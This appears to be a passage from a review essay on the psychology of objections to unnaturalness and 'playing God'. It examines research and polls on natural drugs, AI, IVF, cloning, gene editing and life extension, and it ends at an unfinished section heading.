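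Beliefs about safety seem to explain much of the preference for natural drugs. In two further studies by Meier, Osorio and colleagues, with 350 and 356 participants, people imagined having a medical problem that required a drug. Some first read an argument against the bias and a statement that both natural and synthetic drugs can be good or bad depending on the context. They preferred the natural drug less strongly. The researchers traced this difference to participants' beliefs about how safe and effective the drugs were.

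This suggests that many people choose natural drugs because they expect them to work better or do less harm, and that an argument can change this expectation. However, the choices in these two studies were hypothetical, and some participants may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Researchers could test this better by offering people a real natural drug that they knew was slightly less safe than the synthetic one. Anyone who took the natural drug would be giving up some safety for naturalness. The students who preferred lightning despite finding it scarier made a similar but hypothetical choice.

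### Who thinks that nature is kind

A general belief that nature is good could explain both why people choose natural drugs and why they judge natural harms less harshly. Many Americans hold this belief, and people who have lived through natural disasters hold it no less than others, according to *Americans believe in the benevolence of nature*. The article also notes that botulinum, the deadliest poison in the world, is natural, and that people in the nineteenth-century United States strongly associated "natural" products with contamination and decay, which suggests that Americans have not always assumed natural products are better.

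In *The lasting effect of the Romantic view of nature*, Siegrist and Berthold (2024) explore whether the art and literature of the Romantic period helped shape how people judge natural and human-made risks. They asked 531 people in Germany how far they agreed with 14 statements about nature. The statement that what comes from nature cannot be bad in principle received an average score of 4.2 out of 6. People with a more Romantic view of nature tended to see greater risks in pesticides, genetically modified food, preservatives and artificial sweeteners. The connection was weaker for natural or everyday hazards such as lightning, swimming accidents and birth complications.

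The survey didn't match these hazards for the harm they do, so it can't show that Romantic people judge a harm more harshly than others do because humans caused it. It also can't show that Romanticism caused their attitudes, since people who already distrust pesticides may come to see nature as kinder. Because the survey covered only one country, it can't show whether people with a different artistic history think differently.

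Evidence from poorer countries would be especially useful. Ninety-three percent of the participants in the lightning study were white Americans, and most were students. Rudski and colleagues suggest that people in developing countries may experience nature as less benign, often through disease and famine. If people who regularly face those dangers judged deaths from a heatwave as harshly as deaths from carbon monoxide, the human-cause penalty would seem to depend partly on living where nature seldom does much harm.

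## Why people condemn new technologies as playing God

People can think an oil spill is worse because it came from a drilling platform and still not want to ban drilling. Condemning a technology goes further, because it means objecting to what people do even when nothing has gone wrong. When people condemn a technology as unnatural or as playing God, that may be their actual objection. But they may also be using a familiar phrase to express fear of harm, disgust, wariness of anything new or religious belief.

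### Judgments of playing God and judgments of wrong

The most direct evidence comes from Waytz and Young. In one of their studies, 164 Americans considered 19 procedures, such as cloning humans and testing during pregnancy for desirable characteristics. One group rated how much each procedure seemed like playing God, and a separate group rated how acceptable it was. The correlation between the two groups' ratings was −0.50, so procedures that seemed more like playing God tended to seem less acceptable.

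The squared correlation is 0.25, so the playing-God ratings account for about a quarter of the variation in acceptability between procedures. This estimate is rough because there were only 19 procedures. If they are a fair sample of controversial science, the true correlation could plausibly be as weak as −0.06 or as strong as −0.78.

Different people answered the questions about "playing God" and about wrongness, so the link can't come from people trying to keep their own answers consistent. But the two sets of ratings would also match if "playing God" is simply what most Americans call science they already think is wrong.

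Waytz and Young then asked 365 people both questions about four technologies. The correlation between the two answers was −0.45 for genetically modified organisms, −0.43 for childhood vaccines, −0.25 for military drones and −0.17 for technologies that contribute to climate change. Playing-God ratings account for about 20% of the variation in people's judgments of genetically modified organisms, 6% for drones and 3% for technologies that contribute to climate change. The link for drones fits the distinction between playing God and tampering with nature, since a missile strike has little to do with nature.

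The correlation of −0.43 for vaccines doesn't mean that people condemn them. It could occur even if nearly everyone approved of vaccines, as long as the least enthusiastic people were the most likely to see them as playing God.

The wording of the second study is also a problem. Waytz and Young used a dictionary definition under which playing God includes interfering in "matters regarded as beyond the (appropriate) sphere of human influence". Anyone who agrees that vaccination does this has already said that it is at least somewhat inappropriate, so they are unlikely to rate it as perfectly acceptable.

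Neither study held expected harm constant. A father who believes that vaccines injure children may say that doctors are playing God with his daughter's health and that vaccination is wrong, but really object because he expects the vaccine to injure her. To show that concern about playing God itself leads people to condemn a technology, researchers would have to compare people who expect the same amount of harm.

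### A scale and some small donations

People also differ in how much the idea of playing God bothers them in general. Waytz and Young measured this with seven statements, including "playing God is morally wrong" and "decisions about life and death are better left to God than to humans". Others refer only to a higher power or a non-human authority. Answers to the seven statements were so consistent that the researchers averaged them into one score.

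When 304 people decided how to fund government agencies, those who scored higher on a scale of aversion to playing God gave less to the National Science Foundation. Someone one standard deviation above average on the scale gave about 0.3 standard deviations less than average. The scores didn't predict funding for six other agencies, including the Department of Labor and the patent office, and higher scorers gave more to defence and prisons, so the scale doesn't just measure a tendency to disapprove of everything.

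Results were weaker in a study that used real money. The 275 participants could divide a 30-cent bonus among themselves, a charity supporting stem cell research and a charity that tries to reduce gun violence. Just over half kept all of it. People with a stronger aversion to playing God gave less to stem cell research, but the relationship was weak (standardised coefficient −0.13). Waytz and Young report that removing 11 people with extreme donations changes which results are statistically significant. They kept these people because they had decided in advance not to exclude anyone for giving unusually large amounts.

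The golden rice study is a better test because both charities had the same goal, fighting vitamin A deficiency. One of them promotes rice genetically modified to supply the vitamin. In the study, 306 people divided 30 cents between the two charities. They read in the instructions that the rice was the better solution and that Nobel laureates endorsed it. People with a stronger aversion to playing God still tended to favour the other charity.

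If these participants believed the instructions, they were giving up some benefit to malnourished children to avoid supporting genetic modification. But this coefficient was also −0.13, which means aversion to playing God accounted for less than 2% of the differences in how people split the money. The link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for politics, religiosity and belief in God together. Waytz and Young reply that politics and religiosity can't explain the link, because neither was related to how people split the money. Belief in God was related to the split, though it added nothing beyond the aversion score. With effects this small and 306 participants, the data can't really separate the effect of aversion from that of belief in God.

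### A new procedure that reduces the risks

Perhaps people just dislike what is new. Waytz and Young gave 494 people brief descriptions of two procedures for altering cells in the human body, an established one with known risks and a new one that reduced those risks. People rated the new procedure as slightly more like playing God (3.36 against 3.09 on a seven-point scale) and slightly less acceptable (5.08 against 5.26).

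Participants rated the safer procedure lower, as one would expect if they were reacting to something other than danger. However, the gap of 0.18 points is only about a ninth of the standard deviation of the ratings. Both averages are well above the midpoint of 4, so the typical participant approved of both procedures. The experiment shows a slight preference for the established procedure, which is too weak to call condemnation of the other.

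Waytz and Young tried to rule out ordinary caution by describing the new procedure as less risky. This doesn't fully rule it out, because a new treatment can remove the known risks of an old one and still have undiscovered risks. A patient who prefers a drug with a thirty-year record of moderate side effects to a new drug with excellent early results may trust the longer record more, as defenders of caution recommend, rather than worry about anyone playing God.

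A second experiment, with 903 people, tested whether people dislike novelty in general. Half judged the same two medical procedures and again found the new one less acceptable than the established one (4.98 versus 5.21). The other half judged a new and an established way of sentencing drug offenders. They found the new one more acceptable (4.96 versus 4.70) and saw virtually no difference in how much the two involved playing God.

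This rules out a general dislike of change. Waytz and Young conclude that novelty matters in areas that people think a non-human authority should govern, such as the workings of the body, but not in areas like law, where humans have always been in charge. Their conclusion is plausible, but they tested only one example from each area. Many Americans may dislike how courts already sentence drug offenders and so welcome almost any alternative. A failed sentencing policy may also be easier to reverse than a change to a patient's cells. A fairer test would use several practices from each area, matched for how much people like the established version and how easily a mistake could be undone.

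In the first of these experiments, people who scored high on the aversion scale found both the established and the new procedure less acceptable, with a coefficient of −0.48 in each case. Whatever the scale measures, it predicts objections to both procedures equally well, and it makes much more difference to the ratings than novelty, which had only a small effect.

### Remembering a time when someone played God

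All the results with the aversion scale are correlations, so Waytz and Young also ran a preregistered experiment in which they tried to change the perception directly. Some people wrote about a time they had played God, others wrote about someone else playing God, and a control group wrote about making a meal. Everyone then rated the 19 scientific procedures from the first study.

People who wrote about themselves gave the procedures an average rating of 4.06, compared with 4.04 from those who wrote about someone else and 3.82 from the control group. The standardised difference between the two playing-God groups and the control group was *d* = 0.20. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the playing-God groups would be more accepting than a randomly chosen person from the control group about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect.

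The difference between the groups may also have come from who was excluded. Waytz and Young recruited 890 people but dropped anyone who said they hadn't managed to write an example. That left 743 people, with 318 in the control group but only 217 and 208 in the other two. Almost anyone can remember making a meal, but the people who couldn't think of a time they had played God may have been those who take the idea most seriously. Without them, their groups would look more relaxed about science even if the writing had no effect. Waytz and Young report further analyses in which the unequal numbers did not account for the result.

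If the effect is real, its cause is still unclear. Many of the examples were mundane, and only about a fifth involved science. Someone who has just described running her small business as playing God may decide that the phrase doesn't mean much, and so stop treating it as a reason to object. That would be good evidence that the label influences people's judgments, but little evidence about whether they object to interference with nature.

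Waytz and Young suggest a more direct experiment for future research. People would read about the same chemical change in an organism, caused either by humans or by chance, and the researchers would test whether perceptions of playing God explain any difference in their judgments. None of their studies combines the matched comparisons used for oil spills with a measure of playing God, as this experiment would.

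### Tampering as a predictor of risk

Risk researchers have approached the subject through the idea of tampering with nature. The psychometric model, the traditional explanation for why people fear some technologies more than others, relies on qualities such as how much dread a hazard inspires and how unfamiliar it is. Sjöberg (2000), in *Perceived risk and tampering with nature*, compared these qualities with tampering in two large surveys, one about nuclear waste and the other about a nuclear disaster like Chernobyl. One of the surveys included politicians who worked on environmental issues.

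Tampering predicted perceived risk much better than traditional qualities such as dread. When Sjöberg put them all into the same regression, the traditional qualities lost most or all of their predictive power. Once you knew how far someone thought nuclear technology tampered with nature, you could learn little more about how risky they thought it was from how much they dreaded it.

This strong statistical link could arise in two ways. People might think nuclear power is dangerous because it tampers with nature, or they might describe it as tampering because they think it is dangerous. Sjöberg also describes tampering as activity that seems both unnatural and immoral. If the survey questions covered both qualities, as this suggests, the link with risk doesn't show whether unnaturalness or immorality was responsible.

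The same ambiguity runs through later research. Hoogendoorn and colleagues complained in their 2021 review that nobody had clearly defined tampering, and they defined it as the belief that humans influence nature "in a negative manner" through a technology or a behaviour. This definition is clearer, but it includes disapproval. Someone who thinks a dam changes a river for the better can't see the dam as tampering, however drastic the change.

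One way to reduce this problem is to measure people's general attitude to altering nature and test whether it predicts their views on specific technologies. Raimi, Wolske and colleagues (2020) did this in four studies in *The Aversion to Tampering with Nature (ATN) Scale*. They identified six activities that people see as tampering: geoengineering, genetically modified organisms, pesticides, cloning, gene therapy and nanoparticles. People with higher scores were more opposed to these activities and donated more to a cause opposing tampering.

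The activities on the list have little else in common. Pesticides are decades old and mostly chemical, while gene therapy is newer and treats sick people, so someone who is uneasy about both is probably not reacting to one particular danger. However, Raimi and colleagues also found that scores on their scale were related to trust in technology, a preference for natural things, concern with purity, sensitivity to disgust, environmental values and aversion to playing God. Any of these could be why high scorers oppose cloning.

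Enhanced geothermal energy is a useful case because it is renewable and sounds natural, but producing it involves drilling three to five kilometres into the earth and injecting water into hot rock, which can cause earthquakes. In *How beliefs about tampering with nature influence support for enhanced geothermal systems*, Cousse, McComas and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,003 Americans and 1,028 Swiss. About 80% knew little or nothing about geothermal energy, so everyone first read a page on how it works and its main risks and benefits.

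In Switzerland, people who saw the drilling as tampering with nature were less supportive of it. Cousse and colleagues don't report the same link for the United States. In both countries, people who saw more benefits than risks were more supportive. If tampering were a basic moral concern that people apply to any unfamiliar technology, we would expect it to matter in both countries. Perhaps the difference is due to recent history, since two such projects had failed in Switzerland and two had succeeded in the United States. If so, some Swiss people who complained of tampering may have been thinking of the failed projects.

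### Disgust, fear and absolute opposition

Disgust and fear can both make people reject a technology. Fear is a response to danger, so objections to modified food that are based on fear ought to fade when people learn that the food is safe. Disgust is harder to change with evidence. For example, a person may refuse to drink from a glass that once held a cockroach even after watching someone sterilise it.

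Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016) argued that much American opposition to genetically modified food is absolute and associated with disgust. As Waytz and Young describe this work, people dislike modified food partly because it is unnatural, but also react with moral emotions like those they feel when someone puts a price on something sacred. Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman (2017) disputed both claims. They linked the opposition to fear instead of disgust and doubted that the opposition was absolute.

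Ordinary language doesn't separate disgust from fear very well. A shopper who says that modified salmon disgusts her could mean that the thought of eating it makes her sick, that she is afraid it will poison her, or that she is angry at the company that made it. Questionnaires on which people rate their disgust and fear depend on them using these words carefully. It would help to also record nausea and loss of appetite, which are signs of disgust, and urges to check the evidence or ask a doctor, which look more like fear. Researchers could also test which feeling weakens after people learn about safety tests, and whether their opposition weakens with it.

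The argument over absolutism depends on what people mean when they agree that something should be banned regardless of its benefits. Psychologists call a value that people refuse to trade a protected or sacred value. *The Problem with Morality*, a review by Kovacheff, Schwartz, Inbar and colleagues (2018), explains that researchers often identify such values by asking whether people would forbid something no matter how great the benefits. But a person can agree without having any particular benefit in mind. Someone who thinks genetically modified food is poisonous may also be unable to take the question seriously, just as someone might say he would oppose lead in drinking water "whatever the benefits" because he can't imagine any.

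Another reason to doubt the absolute answers people give in surveys is that some may come from people protecting their reputations or their picture of themselves. In an experiment that Kovacheff and colleagues describe, participants read about a man who had to decide whether to spend $100,000 on saving a child's life or on improving a hospital. He chose the child, but participants still wanted to punish him for having considered the alternative. If people look bad merely for thinking about a trade-off, they have a good reason to tell a researcher that they would never make one.

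A more demanding test would describe a specific child who has no other source of vitamin A and will go blind without genetically modified rice, then ask whether the law should still forbid the rice. People who say yes and give a reason they are willing to stand by are absolutely opposed in the sense that matters to philosophers such as Kass.

Kovacheff and colleagues treat moral opposition to modified food and vaccines as morality getting in the way of progress. They point out that knowledge of science only modestly predicts people's attitudes towards it, and that people tend to reinterpret evidence that conflicts with their values. Both points help to explain why safety data often change few minds. But someone who opposes modified food absolutely can accept that modified rice is safe and useful and still think it wrong to make it. Her objection is about what people may do rather than about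 the facts, so it is a mistake to call it a rejection of science.

### Religion and attitudes to AI

Waytz and Young found that religion doesn't explain their main results on aversion to playing God. In most of their studies, people who thought a technology involved playing God found it less acceptable, even after the researchers controlled for religiosity and belief in God. Aversion to playing God was sometimes higher among religious people and sometimes unrelated to religion.

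Waytz and Young suggest that some religions may make people more likely to condemn new technologies, and others less. Many Jewish and Christian traditions treat God as the only creator, which would make people wary of interfering with reproduction. But Lutherans learn to carry out God's will through their own actions, and some might see a medical intervention as a way to do that. Some scholars think Hindus and Buddhists are less troubled by cloning because it fits with reincarnation. Waytz and Young's participants were all Americans, so these explanations remain guesses.

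AI is a good test of the role of religion because computers don't interfere with reproduction and do little to alter living things. *God or the Machine?* (2026) reports two surveys. One measured anxiety about AI in a nationally representative sample of 1,021 Chileans, and the other measured how much 411 religious Americans saw AI as a threat. Across both surveys, people who were more religious had more negative attitudes toward AI.

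The American survey also examined whether the link could be explained by how progressive people's moral views are, their belief that God created humans in his own image, or their aversion to playing God. *God or the Machine?* concludes that social identity and moral attitudes towards interfering with nature may play a part. The survey is more relevant here than most research on AI because it measured the aversion directly. But at least one scale of this aversion, Waytz and Young's, includes several statements that mention God, so devout people are likely to score high partly because they are devout. A survey of religious people also can't show whether atheists who dislike AI feel the same aversion. It can show at most that some believers who see AI as a threat also think humans are taking on God's role.

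### Moral opposition without nature

Many people oppose AI without mentioning God or nature. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports four studies on whether their opposition is moral. The first analysed American news headlines from 2018 to 2024 and found about as much moral language about AI as about genetically modified organisms and vaccines. Another version of the paper adds that this language increased sharply after major applications such as the chatbot ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E were launched. However, headlines show how journalists write about AI, and readers may not see it in the same moral terms.

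Representative samples of Americans then gave their views on several uses of AI. Between 6% and 44% opposed AI outright, presumably depending on the use. The paper describes this as few, which is fair for 6% but not for 44%. Most opponents said that they would still object if the consequences were good, that a small amount was as wrong as a large amount, and that it was wrong for everyone everywhere. Psychologists associate these answers with protected values. If "most" means more than half, more than 22% of people objected absolutely where opposition was highest, and more than 3% where it was lowest.

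The researchers also found that a single underlying factor best explained people's moral reactions to the different uses of AI. People who morally objected to one use tended to morally object to the others. The researchers take this as a sign of one general moral sentiment, since the risks and benefits vary a good deal between uses. The pattern could also reflect a shared factual belief. For example, someone who distrusts the companies that make AI has the same reason to oppose every product they sell.

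When opponents explained themselves, they usually gave practical reasons. They may have had a moral reaction first and looked for respectable arguments afterwards, but practical reasons are often moral reasons too. For example, "It puts illustrators out of work" describes a consequence and can also be a complaint about injustice.

The last study is the most convincing, because it measured what people did. Participants came back 75 or 573 days after the earlier surveys and did a task in which using AI would benefit them. Those who had moralised AI more strongly used it less, with each standard deviation of moralisation associated with 42% less use. The surveys came first, so people can't have adopted their moral views to justify how they did the task. But those who moralised AI more may also have had less practice with it, and someone who has avoided chatbots for years would probably use them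 less even if she had no moral objection at the time of the task.

An early version of the paper, with only two studies, suggested that resistance to AI stems from moral intuitions. The version with the behavioural study claims more modestly that resistance is partly moral, which the evidence supports much better. In *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, Oldemburgo de Mello (2026) accepts that an absolute objection to AI could be reasonable but questions whether it is, given what researchers know about AI and about how people come to moralise things.

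The surveys establish that many opponents have a moral conviction, but not what it is about, so they don't show that unnaturalness is at work. For example, an illustrator might oppose AI because she believes that companies stole her drawings to train their models, while a priest might oppose it because he believes that only God should create minds. Only the priest objects to playing God, but both would say that no benefit could change their view, that a little of it is as wrong as a lot, and that it is wrong in every country.

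Objections to autonomous weapons can also concern who makes a decision rather than whether the technology is natural. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), which covers public support for military AI in nine countries, measures opposition to these weapons with three statements. One is that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. This closely resembles the statement on Waytz and Young's scale about leaving such decisions to God, except that humans are now the proper authority and machines are overstepping. The other two statements are that the weapons are unethical and that they are morally unacceptable. Someone could agree with those just because she expects the weapons to kill civilians.

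Unease about AI can also come from what people think a job requires. *Fears about Artificial Intelligence across 20 countries and six domains of application* (Dong, Conway and colleagues) links people's fears to a mismatch between the traits they think an occupation needs and those they think AI could have. On this account, someone might object to an AI judge because she thinks judges need mercy and doubts that software can be merciful. Convincing her that it can would answer this objection, but not the objection that a machine judge is unnatural.

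### What people mean by an unnatural use of AI

In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked 589 American participants to each consider 12 uses or treatments of AI from a list of 100. Participants ticked whether each one was unnatural, risky, beneficial, dishonest or likely to reduce accountability, then rated its acceptability on a seven-point scale.

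Together, the five qualities predicted 91.4% of the differences in average acceptability, while risk and benefit alone predicted 69.6%. Unnaturalness made a clear difference of its own. For uses of AI by organisations, the model predicted that acceptability would fall by about half a point if 20% more of the participants called a use unnatural and the other four qualities stayed the same. So people's disapproval doesn't seem to depend only on the harm they expect.

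The 91.4% figure overstates how well the qualities predict acceptability. The same people ticked the qualities and then rated acceptability, so anyone who disliked a use could tick every bad quality on the list. Eriksson and colleagues checked for this by averaging the views of people who accepted each use with those of people who rejected it, so that differences in approval couldn't drive the scores. The five qualities then predicted 46.6%, which is still substantial. The researchers had chosen these five from 12 candidates because they predicted best in a pilot study, so it isn't surprising that they predicted well again.

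It is less clear what participants meant by "unnatural". All 100 items involve AI, so none is natural in the way a forest is, but the share of people who called them unnatural varied widely. It was 97% for having a romantic relationship with an AI robot, 62% for letting an AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and 19% for thanking an AI assistant. For a business requiring its employees to treat AI systems as courteously as they treat colleagues, it was 65%, slightly higher than for letting an AI make the nuclear launch decision.

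Being polite to software doesn't alter a natural process, so the participants seem to have used "unnatural" for behaviour that departs from how people normally treat one another and their tools. They still rated the courtesy rule as slightly acceptable, at 4.45 out of 7, while the nuclear decision got the lowest rating of all, 1.31. Calling something unnatural can therefore be a mild remark about how strange it is, and researchers who want to know whether people object to interference with nature will need to ask about that directly.

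## Whether condemnation fades as reproductive and life-extending technologies become familiar

People who call a technology unnatural may only be reacting to how new it is. Waytz and Young found a slight preference for an established medical procedure over a new one, but their participants had no time to get used to either, whereas opinion polls can track reactions for decades. IVF, in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body and place the embryo in the womb, is an especially useful case because it went from a frightening idea to an ordinary treatment within living memory. Objections to IVF should have faded if they were about its novelty, but lasted if they were about its unnaturalness, because fertilising an egg in a dish is no more natural now than it was at first.

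### IVF before and after the first birth

According to Bailey's *From yuck to yippee*, a 1969 Harris poll found that most Americans thought producing test-tube babies was "against God's will". Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by IVF, was born in England on 25 July 1978. When Gallup interviewed Americans between 4 and 7 August, 60% favoured the procedure, 27% opposed it and 13% had no opinion. Just over half said they would use it themselves if they couldn't otherwise have a child. Bailey sees this shift from revulsion to a warm welcome as typical of how the public reacts to new technology.

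However, the two polls asked different questions. The Ethics Advisory Board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979), prepared for the US health department, reprints Gallup's wording. Interviewers explained that the doctor had used the husband's sperm and that the baby was born "like other babies". They then said that some people oppose the operation because it is "not natural", while others favour it because it lets a couple have a child when they otherwise couldn't, and asked which view was closer to the person's own. Someone who thought IVF was against God's will could still choose the second view. Opponents were offered only one reason, so the 27% includes people whose main worry was embryos or birth defects.

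A Harris survey of 1,501 American women in the same week, which the Ethics Advisory Board also reprints, is more informative because the women gave their own reasons. Overall, 52% approved of the procedure, 24% disapproved and 24% were unsure. Among those who disapproved, 47% (about 11% of all the women) said it was unnatural, another 30% gave moral or religious reasons, and others feared the risks.

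When asked about possible birth defects, only 5% of the women said the procedure should never be available, while 63% wanted doctors to wait for further tests and 24% wanted it available immediately. Eighty-five percent thought married couples who couldn't otherwise have children should be able to use it, so at least 33% would have allowed a procedure they disapproved of or were unsure about. Only 22% would have offered it to single women who couldn't have children, and 11% to lesbians or homosexuals. The laboratory work is much the same whoever the parents are, so these differences probably reflect ideas about family more than concern about tampering with eggs.

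Gallup later reported that 28% of Americans opposed IVF in 1978. By 2013, 12% called it morally wrong and 46% said it wasn't a moral issue, according to a Pew Research Center poll described in The Conversation, which compares the 12% with the 28%. The comparison is loose, since a person can oppose something without calling it morally wrong, and Pew's participants could say IVF wasn't a moral issue. But the fall in opposition is probably too large for the difference in wording to explain all of it. Gallup's *Americans Back IVF; Divide on Morality of Destroying Embryos* reports that in May 2024, when Gallup first asked about the morality of IVF, 82% found it acceptable and 10% found it wrong.

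Another objection, to discarding embryos, hardly faded. In 1978, the Harris interviewers asked women whether doctors should be allowed to fertilise several eggs and discard all but one, and 45% said yes while 40% said no. In 2024, 49% of Americans told Gallup that destroying frozen embryos created by IVF was morally acceptable and 43% said it was wrong. Among people who gave an opinion, support was 53% in both polls. The match is partly luck, because the 1978 survey covered only women and asked what doctors should be allowed to do. Still, Americans seem to have accepted IVF without becoming much more comfortable with discarding embryos.

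### Cloning since 1997

Human cloning started with an even worse reputation. In February 1997, the month news of the cloned sheep broke, a CNN/Time poll of 1,005 American adults found that 89% thought cloning humans was morally unacceptable and 74% thought it was against God's will, according to the Center for Genetics and Society.

In 25 surveys since 2001, Gallup has asked Americans whether cloning is "morally acceptable or morally wrong", regardless of whether they think it should be legal. Gallup's *America* (2003) reproduces the question. Each row of the table shows the average percentage who found cloning acceptable across five surveys. Gallup has no figures for 2024.

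| Surveys | Cloning humans acceptable | Cloning animals acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 2001–2005 | 8% | 31% |
| 2006–2010 | 10% | 33% |
| 2011–2015 | 13% | 34% |
| 2016–2020 | 13% | 34% |
| 2021–2026 | 11% | 34% |

The share of Americans who consider human cloning morally acceptable rose from 7% in 2001 to 16% in 2018, when Gallup described the long-term trend as upward. But it had fallen to 8% by 2025 and was 9% in 2026, and 86% now call human cloning morally wrong. No cloned people exist, so experience with them cannot explain either the rise or the fall.

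A general change in moral attitudes is a better explanation. Gallup's senior editor, Megan Brenan, says that Americans became more accepting of most of the behaviours in the survey over two decades, but that this trend has recently stalled or reversed (Washington Times, 2026). Between 2025 and 2026, acceptance of cloning animals fell from 34% to 27%. Arnold (2026) reports in *Social acceptance of birth control, kids outside of marriage decreases in 2026* that acceptance of having children outside marriage fell by nine points and of gambling by six. Because acceptance of gambling fell too, the decline for cloning animals probably has little to do with cloning itself.

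Acceptance of birth control also fell by seven points, although Americans have used it for generations and still rate it more acceptable than anything else on Gallup's list. So a familiar technology can still become less accepted.

Animal cloning is a harder case for the idea that people get used to new technologies. Scientists have been able to clone mammals for about thirty years, yet acceptance was slightly lower in 2026 than in 2001. Part of the reason may be that most people have never knowingly met a cloned animal and have little to gain from one. In another Gallup poll, 59% favoured cloning human organs or body parts for transplants, 38% favoured cloning endangered species, and only 15% favoured cloning pets. Yankelovich Partners' *America* (1998) found a similar pattern for human cloning, which 33% supported as a way to give infertile couples more embryos but only 13% supported as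 a way for parents to have a twin later. By contrast, 28% of the women in the 1978 Harris survey had tried for a year without getting pregnant or had heard from a doctor that they would have trouble having a baby. Many Americans could therefore imagine needing IVF, or knew someone who needed it.

### Preventing disease and choosing traits

Attitudes to changing a child's genes depend heavily on the purpose. March of Dimes/Harris Research's *America* (1992) surveyed about 1,000 Americans on scientists changing the makeup of human cells. To stop children inheriting a usually fatal disease, 84% approved, and 66% approved if the disease wasn't usually fatal. Approval fell to 43% for improving children's physical characteristics and 42% for improving their intelligence.

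All four uses would interfere with nature in a similar way, so an objection to tampering can't explain why one had twice as much support as another. The gap between diseases and traits fits the distinction Kass and Sandel draw between healing and enhancement. But approval was also 18 points lower for non-fatal diseases than for fatal ones, though both uses count as healing. People seem to have weighed how much good the change would do, and perhaps also cared whether it was medicine.

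Support for preventing disease did not extend to editing embryos once the technology looked feasible. STAT and Harvard (2016) found that most Americans favoured gene therapy for patients with serious diseases but largely opposed editing the genes of unborn babies, even to reduce their risk of serious disease. The Conversation, drawing on other surveys, reports that most people accept gene editing if it prevents a child from inheriting certain diseases. The wording may explain much of the difference between these findings. "Unborn babies" suggests an existing pregnancy, and reducing the risk of a disease sounds like a smaller benefit than avoiding it altogether.

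Embryo editing also began differently from IVF. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos, and scientists and the public immediately condemned him, as Nautilus recounts. Wired reported in April 2026 that two companies launched the year before with plans to make gene-edited babies had already shut down. The 1992 and 2016 surveys therefore recorded reactions to a technology that people have still had almost no chance to get used to.

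Embryo screening differs from editing because it doesn't alter genes. Doctors test embryos that a couple have created by IVF, and the couple choose which one to implant. The objection to altering nature therefore applies less clearly to screening, but the objection to discarding embryos applies directly, and the polls on IVF suggest that this second objection is more durable. People who accept selecting against disease may still object to choosing traits. In the 1978 Harris survey, 27% of women said they would want to pick their baby's characteristics before birth, while 69% would not. The question didn't mention screening, which doctors couldn't yet do, but the answers show that many women were uneasy about designing children when IVF was only days into public use.

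### Living to 120

No treatment can yet make people live for decades longer, so surveys about life extension measure reactions to a description. For its 2013 report *Living to 120 and Beyond*, Pew Research Center asked Americans about medical treatments that would slow ageing and let the average person live to at least 120. 38% said they would want the treatments, 56% said they would not, and 58% agreed that the treatments would be "fundamentally unnatural".

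Other worries were more common than unnaturalness. About two-thirds expected that only wealthy people would have access, and similar shares expected that longer lives would strain natural resources and that scientists would offer the treatments before they fully understood the health effects. Expectations about the economy best separated supporters from opponents. Of those who thought the treatments would be good for society, 70% expected a more productive economy because people could work longer, compared with 25% of those who thought they would be bad. People may have chosen an economic forecast to match their overall view, but they may also have called the treatments unnatural for the same reason.

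Pew gave people a list of statements, so some may have agreed with worries they would not have thought of themselves. Partridge and colleagues avoided this in *Ethical, social, and personal implications of extended human lifespan* (2009) by phoning 605 Australians and asking them to describe their concerns in their own words. *How Do People Feel about Life Extension?* (2010), a blog post that supports life extension, summarises the answers. When asked about ethical issues, 58% had some concern, most commonly that life extension was unnatural. People spoke of "tampering with nature" and "playing God". The most common personal downside they named was extra years of poor health, and the most common downside for society was overpopulation.

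So the leading worry depended on the question. The same person may mention nature when asked about ethics and arthritis when asked about her own life. The description people heard may also have encouraged them to mention nature, because it said that life extension would work "not simply by treating or curing disease" but by slowing ageing itself. Underwood, Bartlett and colleagues (2009) explored such views in a separate Brisbane study, *Community perceptions on the significant extension of life*, using 57 interviews and eight focus groups. They noted that many ageing researchers had assumed the public would welcome longer lives.

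Fear of a frail old age explains much of the reluctance to live longer. Donner, Fortney and colleagues (2016), in *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public*, found that telling people they would be healthy increased the preference for longer lives by an order of magnitude. McKeever (2026), in *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life*, reports an August 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults for National Geographic, in which 64% would accept a shorter life if it guaranteed them freedom from physical and mental decline. But many people don't want a very long life even in good health. In *National Survey Results* (2025), published by a group that campaigns for longevity research, Public Policy Polling asked 755 American voters how long they would want to live if they and their loved ones stayed healthy. Only 17% wanted to live past 100,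 and 40% chose 80 to 90.

In the same poll, 60% of respondents said they would definitely or probably take drugs that target ageing if the drugs were safe, effective, affordable, available to everyone and free of side effects, while 25% said they would not. Those who refused did not necessarily object to interfering with nature. Among Trump voters, 19% said they would definitely not take the drugs (compared with 2% of Harris voters), but only 4% thought human lifespan should stop increasing. Most of the Trump voters who refused therefore can't have objected to longer lives as such. They may not have believed that the drugs would really be safe.

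Crowding is a different objection, because people could prevent it by having fewer children. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* describes an unpublished survey in which 198 British people chose between imaginary populations. Of these, 69% preferred a world of 2 million people living to 100 over one of 64 million living to 75, although the larger population would live 24 times as many years in total. The preference for longer lives over more people began to weaken at around 150 years. If this small survey is a fair guide, people who worry about crowding may not object to living to 120 in a smaller population.

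Attitudes to life extension have changed little where Pew's questions allow a comparison. In 2013, the median age to which Americans wanted to live was 90 (BenefitsPRO, 2013), and 9% wanted to live past 100 (Sagon, 2013, *Who Wants to Live to 120?*). Pew surveyed 8,750 adults in September 2025 (Pew Research Center, 2025, *On average, Americans want to live until they’re 91*). The detailed results show the same median of 90, with 11% wanting to live past 100 (Pew Research Center, 2025). Applying the reversal test would mean asking why the ideal lifespan should be only about a decade longer than the present average. But the 2025 question didn't mention treatments or health, so it can't show whether people have become more relaxed about slowing ageing artificially.

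National Geographic's survey suggests that many people would use anti-ageing treatments despite thinking of ageing as natural. Only 9% saw ageing as a medical condition that science should actively try to treat, but 42% would take a daily pill to restore youthful cell function if American regulators approved it. About two-thirds worried that only the extremely wealthy would benefit, similar to the share who expected this in 2013.

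### Safety, habituation and generations

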